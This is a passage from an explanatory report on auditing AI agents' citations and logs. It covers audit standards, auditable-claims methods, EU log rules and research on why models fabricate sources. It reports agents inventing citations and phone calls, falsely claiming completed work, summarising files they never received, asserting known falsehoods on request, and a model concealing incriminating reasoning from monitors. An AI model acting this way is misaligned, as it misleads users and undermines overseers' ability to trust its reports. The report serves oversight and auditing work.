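The formula represents the run by a hash of all its recorded events, in order, up to the answer. It represents the claim by its position in the answer and a hash of its exact words. The evidence is a list of the cited passages, each with its document, position, quoted text and hash. The last part identifies the version of the documents that the agent used. To check a receipt, software extracts the claim from the recorded answer again, rereads the passages in the saved documents and recomputes the joint hash. If someone has moved the receipt to another claim, run or document version, at least one of these checks should fail.

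The researchers started from valid receipts and made ten kinds of swap, 128 times each. Their software detected 1,275 of the 1,280. They also tested simpler ways of keeping records against some of the same swaps. This table shows how many each method caught:

| What the log keeps | Receipt moved to another claim | Receipt from another run | Different source version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 10.9% | 2.3% | 64.1% |
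| Transcript | 3.1% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Citations and transcript | 18.0% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Citations, transcript and run number | 22.7% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| Joint hash | 99.2% | 99.2% | 100% |

Storing citations and transcripts under a shared run number doesn't guarantee that an organisation's records are in good order. In this test, such records exposed most swaps between runs but missed more than three quarters of the receipts that the researchers had moved to another claim. The researchers introduced these errors deliberately, so the rates don't show how often they occur in real logs.

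A valid receipt doesn't mean that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues had people judge 384 pairs of claims and passages. A checker that accepted every pair with a valid receipt would have accepted 93.75% of the pairs they judged unsupported. The method also relies on the harness to record events accurately. If the harness logged a page that the agent never received, the joint hash would protect the false entry just as it protects a true one.

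### Tracing an error from one agent to another

Someone still has to read the record, which is hard when it is long. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, gave eight models the records of 100 real programming sessions, each cut off before the user gave feedback on one of the agent's decisions. The models had to identify the decision that the user should check and the evidence for it. None scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the study's three measures, even when software had organised the evidence.

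A record with several agents raises the further question of which one introduced an error. Hirsch and colleagues, who traced most of the errors in AI-Q's reports to its orchestrator, used a model judge that works backwards from the final report. For each sentence with a citation problem, it proceeds as follows:

1. It looks in the orchestrator's input for passages that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the orchestrator has added something of its own.
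2. It sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the orchestrator has relied on uncited material.
3. It compares the sentence's citations with those of the supporting passages, to see whether the orchestrator dropped any that the sentence needs.
4. If the orchestrator passes these tests, the judge moves to the agent that wrote the passages and repeats them, until it finds an error or reaches a source document.

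The researchers also sampled sentences from each agent and tested them against that agent's own input. The results for AI-Q differ sharply from the results for its final reports:

| Agent in AI-Q | Sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake | Share of errors in the final reports |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Planner | 22.0% | None listed |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searcher, when summarising | 62.0% | 0.4% |
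| Searcher, when extracting passages | 3.8% | None listed |

The researcher agent made mistakes in most of its sentences, but the judge attributed few of the errors in the final report to it. This is partly because some of what the researcher writes never reaches the report, and partly because the method traces each error backwards and stops at the first faulty agent. If the researcher invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the judge would attribute the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors for which the orchestrator was at fault, but fixing the orchestrator wouldn't necessarily correct all of those sentences.

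Hirsch and colleagues tested the judge's reliability by having people classify 50 sentences from AI-Q into the same categories. The judge chose the same category as the people in 76% of cases. In a related check, it agreed with them about the supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. The judge has to find the right passages at each step back through the agents, so its verdict becomes less certain the further back it goes.

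The researchers made two repairs to AI-Q and tested them separately. Each raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so chance may explain part of each gain.

### Right answers that the log doesn't justify

A model that reads a log can also give the right answer without having the evidence for it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 64 actions from saved runs in which agents did tasks for customers of a simulated bank. The researchers had asked the agents to list the inputs behind each action by short labels such as "in-3".

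In one run, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing "in-3" as its basis. Only a table that matches labels to records can establish that "in-3" means the bill, even though the bill is the obvious candidate because it contains the account number. Without that table, the evidence is insufficient to establish which record the agent cited.

GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read all 64 cases with and without the table. In 28 cases, nobody could identify the cited record without it. The models' answers in those 28 cases were:

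| Result | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Without the table: correctly declined to answer | 2 | 7 |
| Without the table: answered without sufficient evidence | 26 | 21 |
| Of those answers, how many were right | 22 | 12 |
| With the table: gave the right answer with evidence | 24 | 21 |

Even without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record that contained the value in question, in all 64 cases. Its mistake was to report the most likely record as the one the agent had cited.

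A guess that is right 22 times out of 26 may be good enough for an engineer looking for a bug, but an investigator who has to explain a disputed payment can't use it, because the four wrong answers looked no different from the right ones. Asking another model wouldn't reliably expose such guesses, since in 11 cases both models gave the same right answer without sufficient evidence.

Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that were justified by the evidence from 26 to 49, but the number that matched the full record rose only from 46 to 49. So the table mainly gave Sonnet evidence for answers it had already been guessing correctly. Replacing the labels with random codes, which might have discouraged guessing, reduced Luna's unsupported answers from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

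Even with the table, each model gave 15 answers that the evidence didn't justify. A simple program that matched the text and looked up the labels made no mistakes, with or without the table, because it reported insufficient evidence whenever a label had no entry. Yun and colleagues removed the tables themselves, so their study doesn't show how often real logs lack them. All the cases also come from 13 tasks in one simulated bank. A harness can easily save such a table with the transcript and leave the lookup to a program. If nobody saved the table, the auditor should record the connection as unknown, even when the source seems obvious.

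## What counts as independent confirmation?

The two models that Yun and colleagues tested sometimes gave the same right answer without enough evidence. Someone who saw only the answers might have taken one as confirmation of the other. Financial auditors and intelligence analysts have long had rules for deciding when a second opinion adds evidence, and most of these rules also work for agents.

### Why auditors prefer evidence from outside

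The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, publishes *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), the UK edition of the international standard on evidence for auditors of company accounts. Under this standard, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from independent sources outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, and if it is in writing. A company's own records are more reliable if it has effective controls over how its staff prepare and keep them. There are exceptions, since an outside source may know little about the subject. Asking managers questions is seldom enough to show that the accounts are free of serious errors, and an agent's answer to "Did you read the report?" is the same kind of evidence.

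ISA 505 covers external confirmations, in which a third party such as a bank writes directly to the auditor. Under the FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), the auditor must control the whole exchange, from choosing whom to ask to receiving the reply. If the reply comes through the company being audited, the auditor has reason to doubt it.

The freezer agent's phone call would fail this test even if it had taken place. The agent would have chosen whom to call and written down the answer, so the hospital would have only the agent's account of what the supplier promised. An auditor would write to the supplier, and should ask "What delivery time did you offer?" instead of "Did you promise ten days?" People sometimes agree to a figure without checking it, so the proposed standard suggests asking them to supply the figure, although fewer may then reply.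 The same method could work with a model judge, which would extract the warranty period from the page before seeing the agent's claim.

The proposed UK standard also prohibits requests that ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, because the recipient may never have read the request.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, is revising ISA 500. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would update the definition of audit evidence for digital records and strengthen the requirements for judging relevance and reliability. The board is taking comments until 15 December 2026.

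### Testing for false entries and missing ones

Another standard, ISA 315, distinguishes occurrence from completeness. A student guide from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains that occurrence means the recorded transactions really happened, and completeness means no transaction is missing from the records. To test occurrence, an auditor picks sales from the ledger and looks for the invoices and delivery notes behind them. To test completeness, the auditor works in the other direction, picking customer orders and checking that each one reached the ledger.

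All the checks on the freezer log started from the agent's six citations and looked for the evidence behind them. They could expose an invented report, but not a page that the agent read and left out. If the agent had opened a report of frequent compressor failures and not mentioned it, all six citations could have been grounded and the log would still have misled the laboratory. To find such a page, the auditor has to start from the harness's record of fetches and check whether the agent reported what it found in each one.

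Completeness also requires a list of what should be there. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes a simple measure:

coverage = (expected events with at least one validated record) ÷ (all expected events)

Suppose the hospital's rules require the agent to open the price, warranty and technical pages for each of four freezers, 12 fetches in total. If the records show nine of them, coverage is 75%. Brömme warns against taking the expected number from the log itself, because any missing fetches would then be left out of both counts and coverage would always be 100%. Even full coverage doesn't rule out events that nobody expected.

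### Grading the source and the report separately

Intelligence officers use the Admiralty System to grade each report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, advises analysts to judge the two separately, because a source's history doesn't determine whether its latest report is correct. This is hard in practice, and Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that officers treated the two grades as strongly correlated.

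An auditor can't judge a citation's accuracy by the source's reputation alone. A respected journal can misprint a failure rate that a dealer's blog copied correctly from the test report. A source can also be reliable on one subject but not another. The freezer maker's website is a good source for its warranty terms but a poor one for how its freezers compare with a rival's.

Several reports can also come from one origin, which analysts call circular reporting. Suppose a trade journal, a blog and a comparison site all give 40,000 hours for pump B. The journal took the figure from the maker's press release, the blog from the journal, and the comparison site from the blog. If the maker left out a decimal point, all three pages are wrong. An agent that cites all three has only one piece of evidence, the press release.

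To find the origin, the auditor can follow each page's references and compare publication dates and wording. Shared mistakes are especially useful evidence of copying. Two pages can give the same correct figure because each reports a separate measurement, but if both misspell the test engineer's name in the same way, one probably copied the other or both copied a third source.

### What a checkable claim has to specify

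*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, from October 2026, adapts these audit rules to statements that companies make about their agents. A claim can be audited only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

1. The policy that the agent is supposed to follow, and its version.
2. The actions and the period that the claim covers.
3. The records that would settle it, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can get them.
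4. The rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is **contradicted** if the records establish one violation. It is **supported** if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is **undecidable**, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

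The paper applies the method to a constructed case. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, a person must have approved in advance a permission that names the recipient and identifies the attachment by its hash. The agent writes one log, a server that issues the permissions writes another, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, writes the third. The case has five states of evidence:

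| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| A. Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't record what the agent sent |
| B. All three logs agree on an email's recipient and attachment, and the server recorded the approval | This email met the policy |
| C. A user confirmed an email in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission for it | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
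| D. The agent's log names no permission for an email, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state E, the fourth email came from the agent's account, and the server has no matching permission. This looks like a violation, but a person could have used the same account. The agent could also have sent the email outside its logged route, or its log could have dropped the entry. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could have told whether the agent sent this one.

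The paper derives three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent. The first is coverage: evidence that no violating action went unrecorded. The second is authorisation: an independent record that a person approved the specific action, including details such as the recipient. A click in the agent's own chat window doesn't meet this condition. The third is that auditors test completeness separately from integrity.

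The proof of the first condition compares two histories. In the first, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with permission. In the second, it also sent *c* without permission and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both, so no rule based only on the log can correctly return "supported" for the first and "contradicted" for the second. Signing the log doesn't help, because the agent would sign the same two entries either way. But a single recorded violation contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing.

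The paper acknowledges that its case provides no measurements and that its method is untested. Its independent records are also less independent than is preferred under ISA 500, because the firm's identity and IT teams export them. They protect a manager at the firm against a faulty agent, but a customer who distrusts the firm would need a record from outside it.

### From emails to citations

The same method works for citations. The hospital might say that its purchasing agent "always consults its sources". An auditable version could be that in every purchasing decision in March, the agent opened the relevant passage of each source before citing it. The policy would define "opened", including whether a search excerpt is enough. The records would be the decision logs, the harness's transcripts and a log from the hospital's web proxy, a server that all its web traffic passes through.

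If the freezer purchase were one of those decisions, it would contradict the claim, because the agent cited the national guideline without opening it. The citation would still be labeled "supported but not accessed".

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* assumes in its formal model that an agent may leave out actions but never records one that didn't happen. The freezer agent broke that assumption by logging a phone call it never made, so an auditor of citations always has to check that the recorded actions happened as well as that none are missing.

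It is also harder to find a second system that recorded a web search than one that recorded an email. A mail gateway handles every email, but if the agent's search tool runs on the model provider's servers, its requests never pass through the hospital's proxy. The provider would then have to supply the second record. Even when the requests do pass through the proxy, it may log only the site and not the page.

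A note that someone "verified" a citation should specify the claim and the version of the source they checked, just as the email authorisation specifies the recipient and the attachment.

### Which checks are most independent?

This table ranks five common checks on a citation from least to most independent. The ranking is this report's own synthesis, not a published scale.

| Check | What it adds | What it can still miss |
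|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | A second answer from the same training | Anything the model consistently misreads or misremembers |
| Have another model read the saved page | A different reader | Mistakes that both models make, and faults in the saved copy |
| Fetch the source again | A copy that didn't come from the agent's run | Errors in the source, and changes since the agent read it |
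| Ask the register or issuer | The records of whoever is responsible for the source | The issuer's own errors or bias |
| Find a second source with its own evidence | A separate observation of the fact | Errors common to both observations, such as a faulty test method |

The right check depends on the claim, and it isn't always the most independent one. If a second laboratory finds that the freezer stays within 2 °C, that is good evidence about the freezer, but it doesn't show that report TR-4471 exists. Only the institute's register can show that. Similarly, the pump maker is independent of the agent and can confirm that it published a figure of 40,000 hours. But because the maker is selling the pump, the buyer needs a test by someone else to find out whether the pump lasts that long.

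If the same model repeats its answer, the confirmation entry in the audit record should stay "no", because the repetition shows only that the model is consistent, as with Smyth and colleagues' judge. A different model that reads the harness's copy of the page can justify a "yes", but the entry should name that model and the text it read.

How much a second judge adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each judge wrongly passes a share *p* of unsupported citations, and their mistakes have a correlation of *r*, then:

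share that both pass = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose two judges each pass 20% of fabricated citations. If their mistakes are unrelated (*r* = 0), both pass only 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, both pass 12%. If they always err on the same citations (*r* = 1), both pass 20%, so the second judge adds nothing. An auditor can measure this overlap by planting 100 fabricated citations and counting how many both judges miss, but can't calculate it from each judge's separate accuracy.

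Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee that their mistakes are unrelated. Shah and colleagues tested judge models from three companies, and all of them relied on the same faulty list of replaced internet standards.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues note in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) that model judges can favour text they generated themselves. An auditor should therefore avoid using the model that powers an agent to judge it.

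Independence also depends on what the judge is shown. Sanayei and colleagues built a checker called SAURON, in which one model searches an agent's records and proposes findings, each with a pointer to its source. Software compares exact values, such as an account balance, with the source. For findings that need interpretation, a separate model call receives only the finding and the cited content, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it.

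SAURON's developers tested it on 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent, for which people had labelled 2,586 requirements as met or unmet. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, SAURON had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. A judge that saw only the agent's response scored 0.65, which is a good reason not to confirm a decision log by giving a model only the log. Another judge could inspect both the transcript and the final state of the agent's files but scored only 0.52, so access to more evidence wasn't enough by itself. However, that judge was built for programming tasks, and the runs came from an internal collection at Scale AI, where most of SAURON's developers work, so the gaps may be smaller elsewhere.

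SAURON marks a requirement as unmet if it runs out of budget before reaching a verdict. That rule may be sensible when verdicts serve as training rewards, but an auditor should record such a case as "unverified".

### NIST's citation probes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is developing automated checks that run on every citation in an agent's report. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes an open-source system for testing them:

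1. The system receives a research question and a collection of documents that people have selected as authoritative.
2. It assesses every passage in the collection for relevance to the question.
3. It writes a report with citations.
4. Model judges, called probes, check each citation against the documents.
5. It saves each verdict, with the reasons for it, in an audit trail alongside the report.

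The probes test each citation for faithfulness, completeness and sufficiency. A citation is faithful if the source supports the claim, complete if the text conveys the source's full message, and sufficient if the source is strong enough for the claim. ISA 315 uses "completeness" in a different sense. The freezer's "five-year warranty" should fail on completeness, because the agent left out the two-year limit on everything except the compressor. A single endurance test might be reported faithfully but still be insufficient for the claim that pump B never fails.

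Because people select the documents, the agent has little opportunity to cite an invented or unsuitable source. This is practical for a hospital with a fixed set of guidelines, but less practical for an agent that has to search the web for current prices. The probes are in the second row of the table above because they are models that read documents the system already holds. The saved reasons at least let a person recheck a verdict without starting from scratch. NIST's project page, last updated in May 2026, has no figures on how often the probes are right.

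### What EU law requires of logs

The EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and oversee its operation.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). An agent that buys laboratory freezers would probably fall outside both groups.

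Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database checked, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The last requirement is close to what an audit record needs for a citation, because it identifies who did the checking.

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which events to log or who should keep the records. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't satisfy the law where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is one interpretation of the law, not a ruling. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* makes the narrower objection that a duty to record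 events doesn't determine which records would settle a particular claim. Article 12 doesn't mention citations or require an outside party to hold a copy of the log. A hospital that wants the text of every page its agent read, or a second record that the supplier can't edit, should require it in the contract.

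## Does a fabricated citation show that the agent meant to deceive?

With a complete log, an auditor can show that the freezer agent cited a test report that doesn't exist and described a phone call that never took place. A buyer who reads those findings will probably ask whether the agent lied. The citation alone doesn't show this, because an invented reference looks the same whether the model guessed or tried to mislead. Whoever has to fix the agent still needs to know which it was, since the two call for different repairs.

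| Explanation | What it predicts | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap-filling:** the model can't recall a reference, so it writes a plausible one | More fabrication for obscure works, and often a different invention on each attempt | Better search |
| **Rewarded guessing:** training and tests give no credit for "I don't know" | Confident, specific guesses, which become rarer when the model may admit ignorance | Scoring that penalises wrong answers |
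| **Rewarded appearance:** training favours answers that look sourced | More fabrication after that training, especially when a user asks for sources | Checking that sources exist before rewarding an answer |
| **Knowing misreport:** the model has information that the claim is false and makes it anyway | False claims that contradict the model's own context, mostly in its favour, and more often when nobody will check | Monitoring, and training for honesty |

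Only the last of these is deception in the ordinary sense. Several causes can also act together. For example, a model that can't recall a reference may invent one because its training discouraged it from admitting that it can't.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical account of the first two explanations in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

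Their mathematical argument starts from a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A model that can't sort statements reliably can't reliably write valid ones either, so its sorting errors set a minimum for its writing errors:

share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid statements ÷ plausible false ones) − (calibration gap)

The sorting test uses an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and a statement is accepted if the model gives it a high enough probability. For references, the second term should be small, because each correct reference has many plausible wrong versions. The calibration gap measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the first stage of training. If both terms are near zero, a model that sorts 20% of references wrongly will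 get at least about 40% wrong when it writes them.

Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Author names and page numbers in citations of obscure papers are similar facts.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but most tests discourage that. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. If tests deducted half a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above one in three.

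Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an October 2026 essay credited to Claude, relays an example from OpenAI. On a test of factual knowledge, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was 24% and 22%, so ranking them by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

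According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward models that stand in for them during training inherit this preference. If raters also prefer answers with references and don't check them, training could reward invented references.

### An experiment on fabricated citations

Naboulsi tested this third explanation in the November 2026 study of model-written citations, after registering the predictions in advance. The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. Within each field, a third of the questions were of each kind:

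- **Known:** the correct citation is to a prominent work.
- **Obscure:** the correct citation exists, but few other works have cited it.
- **Unanswerable:** there is no correct citation, so any citation the model offers is fabricated.

The 12 models were four successive versions of each of three open-weight models, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first version of each, the base model, had learned only to continue text. The other three versions were post-trained, meaning developers had trained them further to answer users, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and then in a final stage that was reinforcement learning for two of the three models.

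Each version answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone, one asked for at least two academic citations, one said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one asked for a long, detailed answer but did not mention sources. The models produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations.

Database lookup labelled 21.7% of the citations real, 42.9% fabricated and 35.4% unverifiable. The model judge re-examined those that lookup hadn't confirmed. Lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of 50 pilot citations, partly because it can't distinguish an invented work from one missing from its databases.

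With the judge, agreement on the pilot sample rose to 96%, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%, because 88% of them were real. On a harder sample of 150, weighted agreement was 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real. Naboulsi supplied all the human labels, so nobody has measured how often a second person would agree with them.

Lookup also accepted fabricated citations. In a check of 20 citations it had labelled real, eight were fabricated. Naboulsi therefore also sent 6,852 of the accepted citations to the judge, which labelled 1,836 of them fabricated.

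The judge had problems too. Partway through, it began searching less, and the share of verdicts it reported reaching without a search rose from 1.6% to 12.9%. The share of "fabricated" verdicts rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of questions and models had barely changed. On questions about well-known works, the share of citations the judge confirmed as real fell from 66% to 55%, which suggests it was failing to find real works and calling them fabricated.

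The judge's searching later recovered, but "fabricated" verdicts stayed at 50%. Poor searching therefore can't fully explain the shift, and Naboulsi couldn't determine what else caused it. The judge re-examined 500 citations and the results showed no sign that the shift had affected some prompts more than others, but the sample was too small to rule this out. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, though large differences between prompts are more trustworthy.

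### Asking for citations produced more fabrication

The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation. For the correction, the judge rechecked citations that lookup had accepted.

| Models | Question alone | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base, with the correction | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained, with the correction | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| Base, without the correction | 8.7% | 0.7% |
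| Post-trained, without the correction | 31.7% | 57.2% |

Asking for citations roughly doubled fabrication in the post-trained models. Fabrication fell in the base models, but they mostly stopped citing anything when the prompt asked for sources, so the fall isn't evidence of honesty. Nor did it extend to every base model, since Naboulsi later added three models, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72%.

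Length doesn't explain the rise, although longer answers have more room for citations. When the post-trained models were asked for a long answer, the rate was 45%, 28 percentage points lower than when they were asked for citations. Without the correction, the gap was 13 points. The models also cited more sources when asked for citations, which explains part of the remaining effect, because each extra citation raises the chance that at least one is fabricated.

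The result shows that gap-filling is only part of the explanation. The model had the same gaps in its memory under every prompt, but it filled them with invented references far more often when asked for references.

Naboulsi's more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if training rewards the appearance of scholarship, it should raise fabrication most on obscure questions, where a real citation exists but is hard to recall. Fabrication on those questions rose from 5% in the base models to 57% after the final stage, but it rose about as steeply on questions about known works. With 12 models, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had specified. Using 15 models raised the chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

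The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on rewards. After training on example answers, the odds of fabrication were already ten times those of the base models, and after each of the next two stages they were 17 times those of the base models. Training on examples teaches a model to imitate, so it could learn to attach references to its answers without any reward for looking well sourced.

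Naboulsi did show that a carelessly designed reward would favour the behaviour. A simple program that scored answers only on the number and appearance of their citations rated the final version's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the program was mainly rewarding quantity.

In the study, Naboulsi asks whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. His answer is "possibly, but not proven". A model that has learned to do what users ask could produce the same results, because it will supply two citations when asked for two, whether or not it can recall any. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

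None of this measures current commercial agents. The study did not test for deception and included no frontier model. The models in its main test had 8 to 70 billion parameters and answered without searching.

### Can a model know that its citation is false?

A model can knowingly misreport a claim only if it has some information that the claim is false. Models do seem to have information about their own reliability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which larger models estimated fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were right.

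Naboulsi looked for such a signal in citations by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on one of the 8-billion-parameter models. On citations from questions it hadn't seen, the probe separated fabricated from real ones with a score of 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second probe, trained to separate true from false general statements, did no better than chance on citations. The activations therefore differ between real and fabricated citations, but Naboulsi doesn't conclude that the model knows which are fabricated. The first probe may have detected only how familiar each title was to the model.

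The auditor can more easily examine what was in an agent's context. Hetzscholdt's essay points out that a file upload can fail without an error message. If the model then summarises the missing document, the summary is false, but the model may have had no sign that anything was wrong. The agent that cited Volkswagen's ratings page, by contrast, had two failed fetches in its context. Another agent had received a truncation notice before it wrote that it had analysed two texts "in full".

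In those two cases, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the false claim. That makes the error more serious, but it doesn't prove intent, because a model can overlook a line in a long context.

### What laboratories report about false claims

Developers test for such claims and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Hetzscholdt's essay, researchers in one of OpenAI's tests removed the images from prompts and then asked about them. The o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In 29% of samples from a separate external test, GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had completed an impossible programming task.

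Anthropic has reported similar improvements, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. When a prompt required a tool the model didn't have, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything in 26.0% of cases and Mythos Preview in 84.8%. Earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call and a fake result. When the prompt referred to a missing attachment or other missing material, Mythos Preview avoided inventing it in 93.8% of cases.

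Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers agents' summaries of their own programming work. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed the card, 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

Differences this large between models suggest that false claims about missing files and unfinished work aren't an unavoidable result of generating text. The figures fit the explanations based on training, but they don't rule out knowing misreports, which honesty training could also reduce. The laboratories' terms don't show intent either, because a grader can call a summary "dishonest" for contradicting the record without any evidence of what caused the contradiction.

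The clearest example of a knowing misreport comes from cases where someone else asked for the falsehood. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to comply with system prompts (the deployer's standing instructions) that asked it to assert "claims it knows to be false". Anthropic's monitoring of the model found no long-term strategic deception.

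If the reasoning an agent wrote before acting included a plan to cite a report it had just found did not exist, that would be strong evidence that it meant to deceive. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of innocence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Those findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often it hides anything in normal work.

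### When the model admits that it made something up

Users sometimes confront a model with a false statement and receive what looks like a confession. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes such an exchange from 3 September 2026. Sánchez was preparing the paper, an audit of how well agents find facts in large collections of documents, with help from Claude Fable 5. The model presented accurate tables from the result files, but it also made three unsupported claims about the study:

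- It misdescribed what one of the study's programs did.
- It said that the study had no test of questions requiring many linked steps, when it did.
- It predicted reviewers' criticisms on the basis of a set of models that it hadn't checked.

These claims had the same tone as the accurate numbers. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies, checked the source documents and challenged the model. It replied that the tables were real but that it had fabricated the three claims, which it called "statements I invented to sound complete".

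Sánchez could confirm the reply's statement that the claims were false from the study's files, but nobody can check in the same way whether the model invented them "to sound complete". The model wrote that explanation later, with Sánchez's challenge already in its context, and by the same process that had produced the false claims. The explanation may be right, but it could also be just a plausible account of why somebody would invent claims.

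Training can also make a model's confessions unreliable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to give in when a user accuses it. An auditor can test for this by restarting the conversation from the same point and challenging a citation known to be good. If the model also confesses to inventing that one, its confessions are weak evidence. An auditor should be just as cautious about a model's denial that it invented a citation.

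An admission still helps the auditor decide which statements to check first. Sánchez treats the episode as a single observation, not as evidence of how often Fable 5 invents things, and recommends tracing each statement to a source file instead of relying on the model's confidence. In the audit itself, when models had to search the full collection, they gave 72% of their wrong answers with a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

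### Is "fabricated" too strong or too weak?

An auditor can label a source "fabricated" without evidence of motive, just as OverclaimBench could count a false claim of a full review without establishing why the agent made it. Some readers will still take "fabricated" as an accusation, because people usually use it to mean deliberately invented. The auditor can avoid this by stating the finding in full, for example, "The log cites report TR-4471, which the institute never issued."

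Hetzscholdt's essay cites a 2024 paper in which Hicks, Humphries and Slater call the output of language models "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. Critics have called the label misleading and a category mistake. It fits a summary of a file the agent never received, because the model had nothing to check its words against, but it fits less well when the agent's report contradicts an error message in its context.

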